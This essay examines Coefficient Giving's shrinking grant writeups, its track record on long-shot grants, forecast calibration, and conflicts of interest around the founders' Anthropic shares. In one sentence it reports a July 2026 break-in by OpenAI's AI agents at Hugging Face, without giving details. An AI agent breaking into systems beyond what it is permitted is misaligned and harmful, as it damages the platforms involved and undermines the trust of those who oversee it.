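Later pages about CaRLA show what the 2016 decision meant for an ordinary recipient. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2019, its page described the group's activities in one sentence and expressed no reservations. It didn't report how the lawsuit had gone or whether Trauss had overcome the doubts about her leadership. An added note recorded that CaRLA had returned $60,000 it hadn't spent. The 2021 page, for a $400,000 grant, was even shorter. Neither page explained why Open Philanthropy had concluded that CaRLA deserved another grant, although it had published its doubts about the first one.

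Short writeups are harder to defend for larger grants. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The page about them had three sentences, which gave the amount, described Redwood as a new institution working on AI alignment, and named the focus area. The pages for $10.7 million over 18 months in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023 also had three sentences each. Open Philanthropy didn't explain on any of these pages why it preferred Redwood to other groups, what it expected Redwood to achieve, or what might go wrong. One of the last summaries, on Good Ventures' site, covered a $1.1 million grant to Redwood in 2025. It was a little more specific, linking the grant to work with outside researchers under a call for proposals.

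The summaries stopped in mid-2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund now has its own database, which includes the vast majority of its grants, usually within a few months. The organisation leaves out a few grants because publishing them might endanger recipients, invade their privacy or make their work much less effective. Redwood's $36 million grant in November 2025 was more than three times as large as its 2022 grant, but didn't have a page like the three-sentence one published for the earlier grant.

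A database entry gives basic facts such as the recipient, the amount and the date. Some titles in Open Philanthropy's June 2025 list also indicated a purpose, such as "Cage-free Campaigns", but others, such as "General Support", were uninformative. Yet Coefficient Giving still tells recipients in its FAQ that by default its website will outline each grant's purpose and "our rationale for funding it". That answer seems to be out of date, since it describes the old summaries.

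The old summaries remain online, but some are no longer at the addresses people linked to. When Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, checked its link to Redwood's 2021 grant in March 2026, it led to a general page about Coefficient Giving's AI fund.

### Does growth explain it?

In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's communications director recalled that staff used to publish notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and write candidly about the possible downsides of new hires. As the organisation grew, the director explained, "that kind of radical transparency didn't scale well". Many staff felt that the name "Open Philanthropy" no longer fitted, now that openness was one value among several.

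Openness has also changed meaning, and in Coefficient Giving's *Operating Values* it now mostly concerns how colleagues treat one another. They should give honest feedback, check in often, admit errors and consider strange ideas. Staff should still explain their reasoning clearly, but the document doesn't commit them to explaining it to the public.

Growth is a good reason to stop writing at length about small grants, but it can't explain why the largest grants lost their summaries too. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside digest of donors, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety staff at 70 and its expected giving in that field at $1 billion in 2026. If each person works 1,800 hours a year, that is about $8,000 in grants per hour of staff time. Karnofsky spent 70 hours on his two AI posts, which at that rate corresponds to about $560,000 in grants. That is too much effort for explaining a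 housing group's $300,000 grant. For a $36 million grant, it is about 1.5% of the total, and most of the giving it displaced would presumably be delayed rather than lost. A five-paragraph page would take far less time.

The organisation did keep several of the six promises that Karnofsky made in 2016, when he ended the old default.

| Promised in September 2016 | In 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pages on each focus area | Kept, as a page for each fund |
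| Posts about important changes in thinking | Kept |
| Annual reviews | Kept, as a letter from the chief executive |
| Notes from interesting conversations | Some old notes remain online, but the regular practice has ended |
| Detailed writeups of some grants | Largely replaced by short passages in posts about broader subjects |
| Private sharing with trusted people | Outsiders can't tell |

The promises still in place are mostly about strategy. They help a reader understand why Coefficient Giving funds AI safety at all, but they are much less helpful for understanding why it chose one group over another.

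Coefficient Giving still explains some large decisions. When it committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, it said, according to GiveWell, that it had re-evaluated their cost-effectiveness and that Good Ventures had more money and wanted to spend it faster. The explanations for AI grants can be much less detailed. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a 2026 Coefficient Giving post, the head of that work justified more than $70 million for Redwood over two years with a few words about its research record. The same post announced, in one sentence, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. This was Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, more than 500 times the size of CaRLA's first. The post expressed no reservations about either recipient.

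Open Philanthropy also reduced its internal checks. According to the same post, a typical grant in this area now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, staff approved an initial $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Speed may matter a lot if transformative AI is close. But public explanations of the reasoning behind grants have largely disappeared, and they are more useful as a check when fewer colleagues examine each grant before it is made.

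### Would more writing have helped?

Effective altruists have argued online about whether Open Philanthropy should have published more. One critic reproduced the 2021 and 2022 Redwood texts to show how little they contained, and asked for more than a paragraph on grants worth millions. Another reader, who had seen some of the internal analyses and thought them pretty good, replied that publishing them would invite endless nitpicking. This reader argued that all analyses contain errors, and that staff would lose time answering objections that would not have changed a decision. The reader would have liked every analysis to be public, but only if the audience learned to tolerate mistakes, as programmers tolerate bugs in open-source software.

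GiveWell's experience counts against the more pessimistic part of this prediction. GiveWell publishes detailed calculations and has revised its estimates many times in response to criticism, and it still has a good reputation. But it chooses causes where published evidence can settle many questions. Critics of an AI safety grant would more often dispute the staff's judgement, and staff could answer them for months without resolving the disagreement.

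The critics proposed that Open Philanthropy publish a few paragraphs on its largest grants. This would have taken less work, and the objection barely applies to it. One participant observed that an error in a five-paragraph summary is more likely to matter than the average error in a 30-page analysis, because the summary would contain the main reasons for the grant. Another suggested publishing parts of the recipient's application, which would already be written. That wouldn't suit every grant, since a campaign group's application may contain plans it needs to keep from its opponents, but a research institute usually has less to keep confidential.

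Saying nothing about a grant can also do harm, as Wytham Abbey shows. Effective altruists bought this manor house near Oxford as a conference venue, with money from Open Philanthropy. People were arguing fiercely about the purchase before Open Philanthropy published its one-paragraph summary. A critic in the debate over writeups pointed out that readers had little to judge except the price. A prompt account would have let them argue about the expected benefits, the alternatives and the resale value, even if it had not persuaded them that a movement devoted to cost-effectiveness needed a manor house. It might also have shown staff earlier how the purchase looked to outsiders.

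Outsiders have compiled the grant data that are still published. One volunteer built a site that combines the published grants of several effective altruist funders. For a time it showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the fund pages listed newer ones. The volunteer later fixed this. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* used two of the fund databases to count 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, and noted that outsiders didn't know the value of the unpublished ones. Such lists show where the money goes and which groups depend on it, but not why a grant was made if the reasons weren't published.

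### More open than other funders?

In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he knew of no other funder as open as Open Philanthropy. This was easy to believe at the time, because Open Philanthropy disclosed things that foundations rarely tell the public, such as doubts about whether a recipient's leader was up to the job, or a personal tie between the recipient and the person recommending the grant.

The claim no longer holds for individual grants. The Gates Foundation's public database lists each grant's amount, date and duration, with a sentence on its purpose. The Hewlett Foundation usually adds a short description of the recipient or the work. Neither routinely publishes its doubts, and a one-sentence purpose is close to what the law already requires on a private foundation's tax return. Even so, readers will often learn more about what a grant is for from either foundation than from a Coefficient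 Giving entry headed "General Support".

Smaller funders can explain their grants better than Coefficient Giving does. EA Funds' *July to December 2025*, a report on its animal welfare grants, lists 11 grants totalling $944,428 and gives some of the reasoning behind them, for instance that success with modern retailers in Pakistan could spread to informal markets. Its sister fund for the long-term future once explained every grant in some detail, when it made 27 in a round. It later made about 200 a year, and EA Funds came to describe most of its grants in a sentence. Making more grants does make it harder to explain each one, and Coefficient Giving isn't the only funder to explain less as a result. But the 11 animal welfare grants that EA Funds explained averaged about $86,000, and Coefficient Giving has stopped routinely explaining grants several hundred times as large.

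## Have the bets paid off, and can outsiders tell?

A funder that rarely explains its grants can still ask people to judge it by their results. In Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter, Berger wrote that he had struggled for years to describe the track record concisely, until staff drew up a short list of successes for the name change. One item is more than 100,000 lives saved through health programmes backed by good evidence. Berger put the cost at around $5,000 a life in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, so saving that many would take about $500 million, which is plausible for a funder of this size. But those were the safe grants, and the record on long shots is much harder to assess.

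### The hits it claims

David Baker runs a protein design institute at the University of Washington. According to Coefficient Giving, he was already a leader in the field in 2017, but traditional funders would not steadily fund his plan to design proteins with machine learning. Open Philanthropy made the first of several large grants that year. Baker's lab went on to build ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, AI tools that much of protein design now relies on, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The tools may have helped win it, as Coefficient Giving says, but the Nobel committee's account of Baker's work centred on a protein he designed in 2003, long before the first grant. The stronger claim is that the money sped up the tools' development, though outsiders have no good way to estimate by how much.

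Open Philanthropy's early housing grants were small. One let Brian Hanlon, a US Forest Service employee who campaigned for new housing in his spare time, campaign full-time. Hanlon then founded California YIMBY (short for "yes in my backyard"), which helped win SB 79, a 2025 state law that allows apartment buildings near frequent public transport. Berger recalled that a few such grants made Open Philanthropy the biggest funder of the young movement, so its money probably mattered. But it shares the credit with the academics who had already made the case against restrictive zoning and the legislators who passed the law. Most of the benefit also lies in the future. Berger expects SB 79 and New York's "City of Yes" rezoning to enable hundreds of thousands of homes, but developers still have to build them.

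The farm animal figures also depend partly on promises. Coefficient Giving reports that campaigns it funded won cage-free commitments from more than 2,700 companies, improving the lives of over 250 million birds a year. When it entered the field in 2016, the largest advocacy groups had budgets of only a few million dollars, so a big new donor could change a lot. But the groups were already winning commitments by then, and in September 2015 McDonald's had promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens in the United States and Canada. Berger's letter gives a much larger total of 3 billion animals helped so far and projects another 10 billion over the next decade if the reforms last, but it doesn't show how staff calculated either number.

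Outsiders can at least compare this bet with what Open Philanthropy wrote beforehand. In his letter, Berger revisits the organization's public doubts about Lewis Bollard's inexperience and argues that the results have resolved them, though readers may disagree with him about the results.

AI safety is where the organisation took some of its most speculative bets. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, or MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 scholars at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. (Berger disclosed in a footnote that his wife had joined its staff in December 2025.)

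That is impressive growth from a small grant. But Coefficient Giving also notes that MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants, and people selected so strictly might well have found work in the field without it. Comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed would help to separate the effect of the training from that of the selection. This would still measure only careers, not whether the grant achieved its purpose of making AI less dangerous.

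The same problem arises with Redwood Research, which helped analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Smith reported that Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started, and Berger remarked that the early AI bets had "aged really well" and looked prescient. A leading AI company's decision to call on Redwood after a serious incident is good evidence that Redwood has useful expertise, but weaker evidence that it has made AI safer. The word "prescient" fits Open Philanthropy's early choice to work on AI risk, but that choice doesn't show whether its grants reduced the risk.

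Coefficient Giving's page on hits-based giving doesn't list the $30 million grant to OpenAI, one of its boldest AI bets, among either its successes or its disappointments. Karnofsky's time on OpenAI's board ended in 2021, according to Fortune (2025), so Coefficient Giving has had years to answer its own question about whether the partnership changed anything OpenAI did. Outsiders would learn more from a frank answer than from another success story. The grant might have made a powerful laboratory more careful, or it might have given money and respectability to a company that sped up the AI race. Because the page leaves this case out, readers can't use it to judge whether the bets did more good than harm.

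### The failures it admits

Coefficient Giving lists some disappointments. It funded work on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, in the hope of using them against malaria-carrying mosquitoes. The work has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved lives. After COVID-19, it supported advocacy for better pandemic preparedness. The advocacy had early momentum, but the US government never authorised most of the proposed funding. Many of its science projects finished without materially advancing their field, and others stalled.

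Berger regrets that Open Philanthropy gave too late or too little in two areas. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he wrote that it missed several chances to fund work on lead poisoning sooner, although its first investigations had looked very promising. It eventually helped launch the Lead Exposure Action Fund, a $100 million effort with other donors. In his letter, Berger says technical AI safety also had a "slow start". Spending in that area more than tripled in 2025, when the team put out a detailed call for proposals and went on to make more than 200 grants. Berger's explanation is that better AI models had made experiments more useful, so the field now lacked money and people more than ideas.

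These admissions are useful, especially the one about lead, because funders seldom publicise the good grants they didn't make. They are also fairly easy to make, because Coefficient Giving names no recipient that failed, gives no sum lost and describes no grant that did damage. It treats the disappointments as "part of the cost of pursuing large-upside opportunities". That may be true of all of them, but a funder with poor judgement would give the same explanation.

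### Could anyone count the hits?

In 2016 Peter Wildeford, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, proposed counting the hits as a more direct test. Coefficient Giving's lists of wins come closest to such a count, but they omit the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a hit rate from them.

The number of attempts matters because a short record is weak evidence. Even twenty straight failures wouldn't settle whether a funder's long shots have the 10% chance of success they need to break even. Twenty independent grants would all fail about 12% of the time if each had a 10% chance (0.9^20), and about 54% of the time if each had a 3% chance (0.97^20).

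A hundred grants would make a much better test. If an observer required at least seven hits, a funder with a 10% hit rate would pass about 88% of the time, and one with a 3% rate only about 3% of the time. This assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently, which may not be true of AI safety grants. If many of them depend on the same view of how AI will develop, a mistake in that view could make them fail together.

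Picking out successes after the fact makes it even harder for outsiders to judge whether the bets have paid off. If only one in a thousand of Coefficient Giving's 6,000 or more grants were a hit, it would still have about six to write about, more than the three it describes on its page about hits-based giving. The right denominator is certainly lower than 6,000, because many of the grants were small or were never meant as long shots. Only the organisation knows which grants it regarded as long shots when it made them, and what odds it gave them.

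Simply counting hits would also miss the point of Karnofsky's argument, which depended more on their size than their frequency. One Green Revolution could make up for thousands of failures. A proper test would therefore have to estimate the size of each success and the funder's share of the credit, and honest people will disagree most about these estimates. In a footnote to his list of wins, Berger gave the example of the R21 malaria vaccine, whose late-stage trials Open Philanthropy supported. He thought Katharine Collins, who co-invented the vaccine as a graduate student and now works for Coefficient Giving, deserved far more of the credit than the funding did.

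### How good are the forecasts?

Open Philanthropy published one check on its own judgement in 2022. Javier Prieto's *How accurate are our predictions?* looked at forecasts that staff had made while investigating grants, such as a 70% chance that a recipient would reach a given milestone within a year. Staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022, and 743 had come due and been scored.

Prieto first checked calibration, meaning whether things that staff called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Staff were reasonably well calibrated, except that they were overconfident when they claimed to be at least 90% sure. Prieto also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, so staff were only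 modestly good at telling which things would happen.

Few funders have published anything comparable, and the result counts against the idea that the staff were simply fooling themselves. But hits-based giving relies on judgements about rare, distant events, and about half of the forecasts looked no more than two years ahead. Only 13% looked four or more years ahead. A recipient can hire its researchers on schedule and publish its papers without coming close to being a hit.

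The Brier score is also poorly suited to catching the error that matters most here, which is overestimating the chances of long shots. If a forecaster gives 10% to events that really happen 3% of the time, the error adds only about 0.005 (0.07 squared) to the expected score, which would be hard to notice in an average over hundreds of forecasts. Yet the same error would make the funder overvalue its long shots more than threefold. To catch it, the organisation would have to group its low-probability forecasts and report how many came true.

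### An outsider's audit

Outsiders can sometimes test a whole programme without knowing the forecasts. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, tried this in 2022 in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*. Open Philanthropy had given about $200 million to criminal justice reform between 2013 and 2021, mostly to reduce imprisonment in the United States. Sempere built simple models of what the grants might have achieved, using a range of values for each uncertain quantity, such as how far reform would cut the number of prisoners. He compared the benefit per dollar with that of global health charities.

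Sempere's best guess was that the criminal justice grants had done distinctly worse, and he was fairly sure that Open Philanthropy could have realised this sooner. The models are too rough to show how much good the programme did, and their results depend heavily on how much credit the grants deserve for changes in policy. His complaint about timing is easier to assess, because Open Philanthropy had published evidence on it.

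In a 2019 post, *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, Berger explained that Open Philanthropy had at first asked whether a grant did as much good as giving cash to very poor people. GiveWell had since estimated that its best charities did several times better than cash, and Berger thought many grants to help Americans would struggle to match them. In late 2021 Open Philanthropy turned its criminal justice programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, with $50 million to start. This partly answers Sempere, since Open Philanthropy had noticed the problem and left before his review appeared. But the exit came more than two years after Berger's post, which partly supports him. There may have been good reasons to leave slowly, as recipients that depend on a single funder need time to replace it.

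Sempere could do this because the grants were public, the cause had measurable aims, and the funder had said what it was comparing the grants with. An audit of AI safety grants would have only the first of these advantages, a public list of recipients and amounts.

### The stake in Anthropic

One of the founders' early bets on AI, Moskovitz and Tuna's investment in Anthropic, has a value that anyone can look up. They invested while their philanthropic money also supported people who scrutinise AI companies. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) put the stake at $500 million and reported that the couple had moved it to a nonprofit, which would reinvest the returns.

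That figure is now much too low, unless the nonprofit has sold most of the shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* puts Anthropic's valuation at $380 billion in February 2026. After its first day on the stock market that November, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The *New York Times* has described the couple's holding as worth billions, which is consistent with these valuations, but the exact value can't be calculated without the number of shares. Even a few billion would be substantial next to the couple's other wealth, which Coacci put at about $10 billion held personally and another $10 billion in their foundation.

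Giving up any personal profit from the shares removes the most direct conflict of interest. A subtler one remains, because a higher share price still gives the nonprofit more to spend, presumably on causes its founders care about. Someone who recommends grants to Anthropic's critics might be aware of that even if they wouldn't profit personally.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt the development of advanced AI, has gone further. Transformer reports that she publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder could also turn down a protest group because it doubts the group's strategy or leadership, or disagrees with its aim. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish its reasons for rejecting applicants, so outsiders can't tell whether it refused for reasons like these or to serve Anthropic's interests.

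When Smith raised the impression that Berger's organisation was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it was "definitely not". He said it lacked the personal stakes that others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it tried to share notes with the OpenAI Foundation, with which it has many interests in common. That may well be an accurate description of how staff behave, but his answer doesn't address the shares, or Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, is married to Anthropic's president and now works at the company.

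The donors Coefficient Giving hopes to attract may matter more than the ones it has. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer estimated at $37.8 billion in total, using the February valuation. Coefficient Giving invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and Smith called it a favourite of Anthropic's executives. If much of that money goes to Coefficient Giving, it will be choosing who examines the company that made its donors rich. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This overstates the current situation, since Moskovitz's fortune came mainly from Facebook, but it's a reasonable concern for the next few years.

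Some recipients try to avoid conflicts of interest. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Other groups, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. Transformer disclosed in the article that its own primary funder is Coefficient Giving.

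Coefficient Giving sometimes buys shares in AI and biosecurity companies, because some important safety work happens at businesses. Under a rule adopted in October 2026, it will normally donate any equity from new investments of this kind to the Against Malaria Foundation immediately, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). So by default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds.

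This is a much stronger safeguard than disclosure, though it isn't quite complete. Good Ventures already pays for much of the charity's work. In August 2026, it funded Coefficient Giving's $212 million share of a $276 million grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If donated shares one day cover some of those costs, Good Ventures could give the charity less and spend the difference elsewhere, so it could still benefit indirectly when the companies do well. That incentive is remote and far weaker than the incentive from owning the shares.

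The larger gap is that the pledge doesn't cover the couple's older Anthropic shares. It applies "going forward" to equity that Coefficient Giving receives, and those shares went to a different nonprofit. The pledge's stated purpose is to keep the organisation's AI policy work "credibly independent". If shares in a small AI safety business could threaten that independence, a holding worth billions in a leading AI company surely could too.
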